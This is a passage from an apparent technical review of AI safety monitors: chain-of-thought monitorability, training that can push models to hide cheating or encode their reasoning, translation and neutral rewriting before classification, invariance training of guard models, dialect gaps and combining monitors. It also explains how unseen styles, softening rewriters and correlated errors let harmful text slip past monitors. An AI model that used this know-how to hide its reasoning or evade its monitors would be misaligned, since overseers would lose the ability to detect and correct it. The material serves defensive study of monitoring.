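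A developer who compares large samples of a model's reasoning over time could notice a shift in style that a monitor reading one text at a time would miss. Suppose a phrase occurs in 50% of the model's normal reasoning texts and in 60% after its style has shifted. One text reveals almost nothing, but among 400 texts the expected count rises from 200 to 240, and that increase of 40 is four times the typical random variation of 10. The comparison would show that the style has changed, but it wouldn't show whether anything is wrong with the content.

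### Training for readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity", and the experiments with monitors and faulty rewards support the claim that it is fragile. According to several studies from October 2026, developers can also train models to be easier to monitor.

Yan and Hewitt gave a language model a range of attempts by the model to be trained, with the reward each had earned, and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the model with this description in its prompt. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, because the models now wrote openly about the faulty reward. Developers can use the method without knowing the flaw in advance.

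Fu and colleagues tried three ways of training models to mention what had influenced their answers, such as a hint in the prompt. All three generally helped, but the paper also shows that a common measure of success can flatter the monitor. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p₁ of cases with the hint and p₀ without it, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share d of the cases where the behaviour occurs. The share of behaviour due to the hint is at least R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. The monitor's true detection rate r for behaviour that the hint caused then lies between two limits:

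max(0, (d + R − 1)/R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, d/R)

The common measure gives only the upper limit. If p₁ is 80%, p₀ is 40% and d is 50%, then R is 0.5 and the limits are 0 and 1, so the monitor might be catching anywhere from none to all of the behaviour the hint caused. In one of the paper's tests, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6. The two limits are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the hint.

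Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their answers. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an answer. The reward for answer oᵢ compares its probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across all n chains of thought:

Iᵢ = ln P(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − ln [(1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | zₖ, x)]

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the reward is 0. When the researchers added this reward to training against a monitor, the model stopped cheating on the programming tasks, never started cheating on the mathematics tasks and cheated less on the Lean tasks. Coverage rose from 1.7 to 2.6 for programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 for Lean.

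The reward depends on what the model itself can infer from its reasoning, so reasoning that only the model understands also scores well. The run that developed strongly encoded reasoning had by far the highest score. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with a different model, such as the monitor, but did not try this.

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to repair a model that had already learned to hide its cheating. They concentrated on its least informative reasoning and penalised it for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought. This penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, so it still missed most cases. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model only to write equally long reasoning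 raised the share caught to just 3.9%.

These methods address missing content and, to some extent, private codes. But neither the reward nor the penalty would obviously discourage a model from shifting into another language, dialect or register. The model can already use these, so reasoning written in them could be just as informative about its answers without giving any existing wording a new meaning. Keeping that reasoning readable to a monitor would take a separate measure, such as DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language.

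## Does rewriting text in a neutral style before checking it help?

Translating messages into English often helps monitors that perform poorly in the original language. The case for rewriting English text in a neutral style is weaker, partly because language models tend to soften offensive text when they paraphrase it.

Both methods are forms of style normalization, in which a second model, the rewriter, turns a text x into a standard version R(x). The monitor then uses the new score s(R(x)), either alone or with the original score s(x). A perfect rewriter would make two texts that say the same thing in different styles nearly identical, so the monitor could hardly treat them differently.

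### Effects on the monitor, and costs

Removing a style cue also shifts the monitor's scores. The invented monitor that had learned to treat slang as a sign of harm scored apparent threats 0.97 with slang and 0.31 without, and other messages 0.69 with slang and 0.03 without. If a rewriter removes all slang, only the scores 0.31 and 0.03 remain. At the old threshold of 0.5, the monitor would raise no false alarms but would miss every threat, so the operator would have to lower the threshold, for instance to 0.2.

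With the new threshold, the monitor would be right 80% of the time on messages like those in its training data, down from 90% when it could use the slang. Rewriting helps when slang is unrelated to harm. The old monitor would then be right half the time, because its verdicts depend only on slang, while the monitor that reads rewritten text would still be right 80% of the time.

Rewriting also takes time and computation. If the rewriter and the monitor are language models of the same size, and the rewritten message is as long as the original, rewriting roughly triples the computation, because the rewriter must read the message and write a new version before the monitor reads it. The total is roughly four times as much if the monitor also scores the original. The delay grows by more than that, because a language model can read many words in parallel but usually writes them one after another.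 The relative increase in computation is far larger when the monitor is a small classifier, since a translator with 8 billion parameters is about 70 times the size of a typical classifier with 110 million.

### Translating the non-English parts of a prompt

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,500 different prompts from students in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. The prompts had led image generators to produce pictures the students considered harmful, and many mix English with local languages. The researchers ran ShieldGemma and Perspective API on the mixed prompts as written, and again after Google Translate had put the non-English parts into English.

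| Verdict before and after translation | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Passed, then flagged | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged, then passed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged both times | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the prompts that monitors flagged only after translation into English. For ShieldGemma, these were 2.13% of all mixed prompts, or 39% of those it flagged in English. But ShieldGemma also passed 32% of the prompts it had flagged in mixed form once they were translated. Overall, the share it flagged rose only from 4.9% to 5.5%, and Perspective's share rose from 20.6% to 20.9%. Distinguishing these net shifts from chance with McNemar's test would require about 4,500 mixed prompts for ShieldGemma. For Perspective it would require about 44,000, which is more than twice the size of the whole dataset.

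The comparison has no correct verdicts to check against, so it can't show how translation affected misses and false alarms. In one published example, a monitor flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but passed it once the word became "rope", which clearly corrected a false alarm. In another, a request for a picture of a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" passed but was flagged once the word became "mosque". The first verdict was a miss only if the operator counts religious offence as harm. The organisers had also encouraged participants to write harmless-looking prompts, so a monitor that reads only the text may have been right to pass many of them.

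### Translating whole messages

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared how well toxicity classifiers worked on messages in their original language and on the same messages translated into English. People had written and labelled the messages. For each language, the table gives the highest AUC that any combination of tools achieved. Only some of the classifiers used on the untranslated messages had been trained on similar data.

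| Language | Untranslated, no similar training data | Untranslated, similar training data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
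| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |

In nine of the ten languages that allow the comparison, translating text before classifying it worked better than using a classifier without similar training data. Translation beat classifiers that had such data in three of seven languages, so an operator with good labelled data in a language may gain little from translating.

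Translation won in 13 of 16 languages by the paper's own count. That count includes Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where every AUC was between 0.38 and 0.49, worse than a random ranking. Most of these test sets contain thousands of messages, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lowest scores. One possible explanation is that the harmful and harmless labels were accidentally reversed, in which case the four wins in this group would become losses and the loss in Hindi would become a win. Whatever the cause, the scores in these six languages are poor evidence that translation helps.

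Choosing the best combination after seeing the test results also favours translation, because translation allows more combinations. But with the same classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

The AUC doesn't show whether translation mainly reduces misses or false alarms. Misses offer more room for improvement, at least for some guard models. On two multilingual sets of prompts in *SingGuard* (2026), about 95% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged were harmful, but it missed 42% of the harmful prompts in one set and 71% in the other. Translation probably adds few false alarms. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) tested translation systems on 207 languages and found a marked increase in toxicity in under 1.5% of translations. It didn't measure how often translation removed toxicity, which would cause misses.

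Translation helped classifiers most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation software, so it could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. But translating first made an AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B, more accurate in six of the seven languages with the least data.

### Neutral rewriting within English

Evidence on rewriting English text comes mostly from systems other than harm monitors. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a rewriter to undo small changes meant to mislead text classifiers. In a sentiment classification test, it improved accuracy on altered texts by over 4% compared with earlier defenses, and reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.5%. General-purpose rewriting can reduce ordinary accuracy much more. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023),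 back-translation cut the success rate of a hidden trigger from 100% to 42.2%, but also cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts from 95.3% to 85.8%.

Studies of chat models measure the models' replies, not a monitor's verdicts. In *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025), rewriting restyled harmful prompts in a neutral style reduced unsafe replies on one dataset to an average of 6%. The original prompts, before any restyling, had a rate of 32%, which suggests that the rewriter removed more than style. The "Paraphrase" method in *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the safety examples used in training rather than incoming text.

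For dialect, the back-translation check by Kim and colleagues comes close to a test of normalization. OpenAI's moderation service nearly always gave the back-translated prompts the same verdict as the standard originals. But a model had also written the dialect versions, which may make them easier to convert than people's own writing, and the service had reacted only slightly to dialect even before the back-translation.

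### When the rewriter softens or refuses

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slang or offensive expressions, without telling it to tone them down. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which was which. After paraphrasing, 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and 51.6% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% had become informal or formal. The shift was strongly towards milder language, whereas inconsistent ratings alone would have moved about as many sentences up the scale as down.

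A monitor that reads only such paraphrases would miss abuse that consists of the words themselves. In one example, a question about sexual health opened with a slur. The paraphrases kept the question but replaced the slur with "individual" or left it out. Ferrara's team didn't run a monitor on the sentences, so the effect on miss rates is unknown.

How much softening an operator can tolerate depends on how well the monitor reads the original. Suppose it catches a share d of harmful texts in their original style and a share d′ of faithful rewrites, and the rewriter softens a share q so much that the monitor passes them. Replacing the originals reduces misses only if:

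(1 − q) · d′ > d, or q < 1 − d/d′

If a monitor catches 60% of harmful texts in their original style and 90% after faithful rewriting, the benefit disappears once the rewriter softens a third of them enough to escape detection. Rewriters may also make more errors on disguised harmful text than on harmless text. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026), a study of Chinese internet slang, found that every model tested translated disguised toxic content less well than harmless content.

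Refusals are rarer but can also cause misses. GPT-4o-mini directly refused only 232 of Ferrara and colleagues' 70,041 paraphrasing requests. If a monitor receives a polite refusal in place of the message, it may well score the refusal as safe. *Translate, then Detect* reduced refusals in every language by training Llama 3.1 8B further on translation data. This raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more data. A simpler precaution is to score the original whenever the rewriter refuses.

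### Converting dialect into standard English

A rewriter may standardise dialect even if nobody asks it to. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuation of a sentence six language models preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", which is the kind of correction the title refers to. The paper did not test conversion before moderation, but a model with the same preference could easily convert text to standard English when asked only to paraphrase it.

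For the paper's dataset, Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English. A sentiment classifier gave 18.6% of them a different label after translation. Labels became more positive in 2,154 cases and more negative in 1,091. The translation may have softened some tweets, or the classifier may have rated tweets in the dialect as more negative than they were.

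To separate these explanations for the six language models, the researchers translated the tweets back into dialect. They then looked only at tweets that a model labelled the same way in both dialect versions:

consistency = P(same label in dialect and standard English | same label in both dialect versions)

Depending on the model, 13–48% of these tweets still received a different label in standard English. Translation errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, although translating back can hide a loss of tone. These labels are for sentiment rather than harm, but converting dialect for a harm monitor could likewise correct some biased verdicts and hide real hostility in other cases.

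Some rewriting errors come from grammar. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that the habitual "be" causes problems for speech recognition and for software that identifies dialect features. The conversion instructions in *Say It Another Way* (2025) tell a model to preserve the meaning, but their example turns "I am at the office" into "I be at the office", which means the speaker is regularly there, not that they are there now. The word "been" can cause a similar error. According to the grammar guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), "They been left" means that they left long ago. Rewriting it as "They have left" loses the "long ago".

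### Why the monitor should also read the original

In an invented example, a monitor looks for reports of repeated workplace safety violations and flags messages that score at least 0.5. An employee writes "The fire door be open", meaning the door is regularly open.

| Text the monitor reads | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "The fire door be open." | Regularly open | 0.58 |
| Faulty rewrite: "The fire door is open." | Open now | 0.31 |
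| Correct rewrite: "The fire door is usually open." | Regularly open | 0.74 |

The monitor misses the report if it sees only the faulty rewrite, but catches it if it scores both versions and flags the message when either score is high enough. Scoring both also helps when the monitor, rather than the rewriter, misinterprets "be". It might give the original only 0.35 but still flag the message because of a correct rewrite. A large difference between the scores also gives a human reviewer a reason to compare the two versions.

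A monitor can check both the original text and the neutral rewrite, and flag the text if either version is flagged. It then misses a harmful text only if both versions pass, but it also raises a false alarm if either version of a harmless text is flagged. Under this rule, ShieldGemma would have flagged 7.0% of the mixed prompts in *Going PLACES*, compared with 4.9% if it checked only the originals.

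Rewriting also removes evidence that is present only in the original's style. A developer may want to know that a model's reasoning has drifted into an unusual shorthand, but a rewriter would hide the change by turning every text into ordinary prose. The rewriter may have to guess what the shorthand means, and a wrong guess can read as smoothly as a correct one.

When a model is trained against a monitor, rewriting its output in a neutral style still leaves pressure to evade detection, because the rewriter becomes part of the monitoring system. If the model loses reward only when the rewritten text is flagged, training could favour wording that the rewriter softens or misreads.

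## Can a monitor be trained or instructed to ignore style?

A developer can train a monitor to give the same score to texts that mean the same thing (invariance training) or, if the monitor is an AI judge, improve its grading instructions. Both methods can make verdicts depend much less on style. But the gains are less reliable for styles that differ from the training data, and a monitor can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

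### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos developed a form of invariance training that needs no human labels. The monitor scores n versions of a reply, and a rule turns these scores, p₁ to pₙ, into a single target p̂. Training then reduces the average distance between the scores and the target:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

The target could simply be the mean or median of the scores. Pinneri and Louizos instead propose a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether a few scores lie far from the rest. They convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and measure the skew from the three quartiles:

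skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

A score of 1 means safe. If a few versions score much higher than the others (positive skew), the target is a low value, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, the target is a high value, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile.

The table shows the three targets for two invented sets of five scores.

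| Scores of the five versions | Skew | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.52, 0.90, 0.95 | +0.77 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70 | −0.77 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the mean and median of the first set would train the monitor to pass all five versions, while the skew-aware target would train it to flag them. If the text is harmful, the two high scores are errors and the skew-aware target is correct. In the second set, however, only the skew-aware target would train the monitor to pass the text. The skew-aware rule follows the main cluster of scores, so it isn't always the most cautious choice.

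None of these rules checks whether the main cluster of scores is right. If each of five wordings has an independent 30% chance of getting the wrong verdict, the majority will be wrong only 16% of the time, so moving the scores toward the main cluster corrects more errors than it creates. But if that chance is 60%, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, and training will reinforce the error.

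The loss also doesn't penalise a monitor for ignoring the content. A monitor that scores every text 0.99, rating it as safe, has a loss of zero and never changes its verdict, but it misses all harmful text. Training with the mean as the target moved the guard models in this direction. For the three smaller ones, it reduced flips among ambiguous replies to 3%, compared with 32% for the skew-aware target. But it did this by pushing scores up, and some models no longer confidently rated any reply unsafe. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.3% with the mean and rose by 2.4% with the skew-aware target.

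### Gains in consistency and new false alarms

Pinneri and Louizos report that skew-aware training reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58%, which matches the average relative fall in flip rates. They also report that accuracy improved by about 2.5% in relative terms (1.6 percentage points) on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

The table shows each guard model before and after training. The flip rates in the second column give equal weight to replies first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. The last column covers only replies that were first rated confidently safe and then reworded in the four conspicuous styles, such as pirate talk, which were not used in training.

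| Guard model | Flip rate, ordinary paraphrases | Accuracy | Flip rate, unseen styles, safe replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian, larger | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian, smaller | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
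| ShieldGemma, larger | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, smaller | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell the most in relative terms, but the model still gave the wrong verdict on about half of the BeaverTails replies.

In the unseen styles, three of the six models flipped their verdicts on more of the replies they had first rated confidently safe. These flips are false alarms if the replies are harmless, as most ordinary traffic is. If 95% of texts were confidently safe and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the larger Granite Guardian's overall flip rate in these styles would rise from 20% to 28%. All six models flipped their verdicts on fewer of the replies they had first rated confidently unsafe, but those rates probably come from very few replies.

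The flip rates before and after training also don't cover the same replies, because each version of a model groups the replies by its own scores. Pinneri and Louizos show how much this can matter using temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 5 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.61, which moves a reply from the safe group to the ambiguous one but can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling still reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%, purely by changing which replies were in that group. Regrouping could also explain some of the apparent gains from training, but not the gains in accuracy.

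Training a monitor to be consistent can create a false alarm, as one published pair of sentences shows. Before training, the larger Llama Guard 3 flagged "Don't let anyone in" but passed the milder "Prevent any unauthorized access". After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44, and the verdicts agreed only because it flagged the milder sentence too.

### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

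Human ratings can prevent a model from becoming consistent by ignoring the content. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model on replies that people had rated, together with a paraphrase of each. If r is the model's score, s the rating, y the reply and ỹ its paraphrase, the loss is:

L = (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The second term penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently, and α, which the researchers set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. A model that gave every reply the same score would do badly on the first term.

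They tested the model on RewardBench's pairs of better and worse replies, and on versions of the same items altered in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant additions. Most changes applied equally to both replies, so the better one should still have scored higher. The table shows how often it did.

| Type of item | Standard training: original | Standard training: altered | Consistency training: original | Consistency training: altered |
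|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Coding and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training made the reward model less accurate on the original items but more accurate on the altered ones, except in the safety category. In that category, altering the items reduced accuracy by less than it had before training, but only because accuracy on the original items was now lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. But the data contained no coding or mathematics examples either, and accuracy on altered coding and mathematics items improved.

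The benefit extended well beyond paraphrases. On difficult chat items, paraphrasing alone reduced accuracy by about 6.5 points with either kind of training, while the loss from all other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. In the safety category, the loss from paraphrasing fell from 11.8 to 3.9 points, so accuracy on paraphrased safety items rose from about 73% to 75%, even though accuracy across all alterations fell.

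A reward model should also remain reliable when a system searches for replies that the model scores highly. Wu and colleagues generated 64 replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. An AI judge preferred the replies chosen by the consistency-trained model in up to 59% of cases. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured replies chosen by a reward model adapted to its own writing. The comparison also measured the quality of replies rather than their harmfulness.

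### Adding dialect to the training data

A developer can also add training examples in the styles that a monitor misjudges. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining a small language model of the same type as the NSFW-T classifier, which had raised many false alarms on image prompts in some dialects. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share written in the five dialects. To prevent leakage, they kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set.

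They also tried two ways of making better use of scarce dialect examples, after dividing the prompts into twelve groups (six varieties of English, each with harmful and harmless prompts). Balanced sampling draws equally from all groups at each training step, so the few dialect prompts come up again and again. A worst-group objective also gives more weight to groups on which the classifier is doing badly. If group g has weight q_g and average loss ℓ_g, the weight is updated before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1:

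q_g ← q_g · e^(0.01·ℓ_g)

The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column is the average difference in false-alarm rate between a dialect and standard American English.

| Training data and method | Accuracy in the worst group | False-alarm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.5% dialect, ordinary training | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 0.5% dialect, balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 |
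| 0.5% dialect, balanced sampling and worst-group objective | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 1% dialect, ordinary training | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 99.95% | 0.0 |

Training only on standard English produced a large gap between standard English and dialect prompts, which would not have been visible from the overall accuracy of 95%. The gap almost disappeared when 1% of the training prompts were in dialect. That was only about 42 of roughly 4,150 prompts, or about eight per dialect.

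At 0.5%, balanced sampling accounted for nearly all of the worst-group objective's improvement. But results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 5.6 to 6.8 points) that even the fall from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the more complicated objective and only weak evidence for balanced sampling.

The near-perfect scores suggest that the task was too easy. GPT-5.4 wrote the harmless prompts by expanding photo captions, with instructions to favour dense keywords and terms such as lens settings. The published examples of harmful prompts read more like ordinary sentences, so a classifier could learn to treat a list of photographic keywords as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Some dialect versions turned the keywords into something closer to a sentence, which would make such a classifier more likely to flag those versions. This could explain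 why the gap appeared only in false alarms, with almost no difference in how many harmful prompts the classifier caught.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to real differences between safe and harmful content, and they checked that no test prompt duplicated a training prompt. That check can't rule out a shortcut present in both the training and test prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions in both sets, so eight examples may have been enough to learn its rendering of a dialect but not the speech of a real community. The experiment shows that unbalanced training data can produce a dialect gap, but not that it caused NSFW-T's gap. NSFW-T had also caught more of the harmful prompts when they were written in African American English, and the retrained classifiers showed no such difference.

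### Guards trained on local languages

Guards trained on text from the people they serve give better evidence about real usage. Everyday English in Singapore, known as Singlish, mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard built for Singlish and used by the Singapore government. A large OpenAI model, left unchanged, converts each text into numbers, which a small classifier uses to label the text. The classifier was trained on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums.

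The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on the local comments, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Combining them raised the score only slightly, to 81.5. In a pilot test, training Llama Guard 3 on about 31,000 Singlish sentences raised its F1 on a Singlish benchmark from 55.2 to 89.8. Local data may have helped partly by teaching the guards the researchers' definitions of harm, since the tests used LionGuard's own categories.

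Real text seems to matter because translation can distort harmful content. When Tan and colleagues added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the training data, scores fell. They suspect that the translating model removed some of the toxicity or misunderstood the context. LionGuard 2 remains weaker in Tamil. Its F1 on one benchmark was 66.6, compared with 73.4 for Google's moderation service and 73.0 for Llama Guard 4.

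*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages, using translations that native speakers checked and corrected. Many existing guard models did poorly in these languages, and nearly half scored an F1 of 53.1 or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter model on their own data. It was competitive with models up to 30 times larger, though it still did better in English than in the African languages.

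The data contain two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. In the scenario about fake charities for refugees, a harmless prompt asks how to register an aid organisation and a harmful one asks for help with a fundraising fraud, so a guard can't separate them by topic alone. But the instructions for writing the prompts called for either benign or highly dangerous requests, so the data contain few borderline cases. The test prompts came from the same process, so a guard may perform worse on prompts people write themselves.

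### Changing the grading instructions

Improving an AI judge's instructions can be an effective remedy that takes much less work than training. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini stricter instructions to consider only usable harmful content. The addition that had flipped 19.9% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies then flipped only 1.7%.

Telling the judge to ignore tone can't by itself explain the improvement, because the original instructions already included a rule to judge content rather than tone and a warning about the kind of addition that misled the judge most often. The stricter instructions were shorter and defined harm more narrowly, but with only two sets of instructions to compare, we can't tell which difference mattered.

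The stricter instructions didn't remove every effect. One addition that made refusals sound more dangerous flipped 2.3% of correct verdicts under the stricter instructions, up from 0.4% under the original ones. The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted all the additions even with the original, less effective instructions as its rules.

Zhou and colleagues tested fixed additions, so their result may not extend to paraphrase or dialect. Instructions to ignore style presumably can't help a judge that doesn't understand the text. For example, a model that can barely read romanised Bengali needs training data or a translation.

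### When style carries meaning

Invariance training assumes that two versions of a text deserve the same score. That assumption fails when the wording is part of the harm, as when one version of a complaint contains a slur and the other a neutral word. If a monitor must score both versions alike, it will either flag the harmless complaint or pass the abusive one.

Training on faulty paraphrases leads to the same mistake. Both terms in the loss that Wu and colleagues use are zero when the model gives the original and its paraphrase the original's rating. If a paraphraser turns a threat into a harmless remark, the model therefore learns to score the harmless remark like a threat. The filter that Pinneri and Louizos use removes only some of these errors. The errors may also be systematic, because language models tend to soften offensive text. A monitor trained on many softened versions could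 learn to ignore the words that made the originals abusive.

Developers can reduce this risk by also training on pairs that share a style but differ in meaning. For texts x and x′ that say the same thing, the two harm scores should be close. For a harmful text h and a harmless text b in the same style, they should differ by at least some margin m:

s(x) ≈ s(x′), and s(h) − s(b) ≥ m

A monitor would have to avoid relying on style to meet the first condition and take content into account to meet the second. People who know the language variety would have to decide which pairs have the same meaning.

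### Styles absent from training

An evader can look for styles that the developer left out of training. Even after training, at least one of the four unseen styles flipped the verdict on 17–37% of the replies that Pinneri and Louizos's guard models had first rated confidently unsafe. Nobody had chosen those styles to defeat the models. Pinneri and Louizos say that their method addresses natural variation rather than deliberate attacks, and suggest combining it with training on attacks. Wu and colleagues also designed their alterations without targeting a particular reward model, and expect alterations optimised against one to do more damage.

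Training a monitor on more varied text can still make it harder for a policy to find a style that evades detection. Chat models, for example, were less likely to comply with harmful requests after training on safety examples in varied grammatical forms. Wu and colleagues also saw improvement on alterations other than paraphrases, which suggests that a developer need not anticipate every style. But a policy trained against a fixed monitor can keep trying new styles after the monitor's training has ended. The developer could add examples of each newly discovered weakness to the monitor's training data, but someone would first have to notice the misses, which the monitor doesn't flag. Regular human review of texts that the monitor has passed could uncover some of them.

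## Do several monitors catch what one misses?

Combining monitors reduces misses only if the monitors miss different texts. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. A combination that catches more harmful text also tends to flag more harmless text.

### Three ways to combine verdicts

An operator can flag a text if any monitor flags it, if a majority do, or if the average of their scores exceeds a threshold. Suppose three monitors, each with a threshold of 0.5, score a text 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The first rule flags the text, and so does averaging with the same threshold, because the mean is 0.57. The majority rule passes it because only one monitor flags it.

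Averaging monitors' scores reflects how confident each monitor is, but the scores need a common scale. In the dialect tests by Kim and colleagues, NSFW-T flagged prompts that scored above 0.5 and LatentGuard flagged those above about 9.01, so LatentGuard would dominate a plain average.

The next table assumes that each monitor alone misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 2% of harmless ones. If two monitors' errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful texts. A harmless text passes only if both monitors pass it, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%.

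| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses and false alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 2% | 10% and 2% |
| Either of two flags | 1% | 3.96% | 10% and 2% |
| Any of three flags | 0.1% | 5.9% | 10% and 2% |
| Majority of three flags | 2.8% | 0.12% | 10% and 2% |

Real monitors are usually somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that see the same input. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful texts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

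P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error, the pair in the example would miss 5.5% and falsely flag about 3%.

An operator willing to accept more false alarms could also reduce misses by lowering one monitor's threshold. A second monitor is therefore worth adding only if the pair misses less than the first monitor would alone at the same false-alarm rate.

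### Running the same monitor again

Repeated scoring reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each reply three times with the addition that misled it most, and took the majority verdict. The flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. If the verdicts had flipped independently, it would have fallen to about 10%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent in its errors. The addition that misled it most flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts in a single scoring, and 11.9% flipped in all three.

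Asking a model the same question several times helps more when its answers vary. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of language models on legal and safety questions, found that taking the majority answer improved 18 of 20 models. The model whose answers varied most gained most, while consistent models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed.

### Different blind spots and shared ones

One monitor can catch harmful replies that another misses. After the addition that misled Llama Guard 4 most, it missed 56 of Zhou and colleagues' 300 harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini missed at most 12 of the same replies, so flagging a reply whenever either monitor did would also have missed at most 12. The pair would have been less reliable against the addition that misled GPT-4o-mini most, because it also misled Llama Guard 4. GPT-4o-mini missed 65 replies and Llama Guard 4 missed 46, so the pair could have missed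 up to 46. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted both additions, so choosing a better monitor may be more useful than combining two weak ones.

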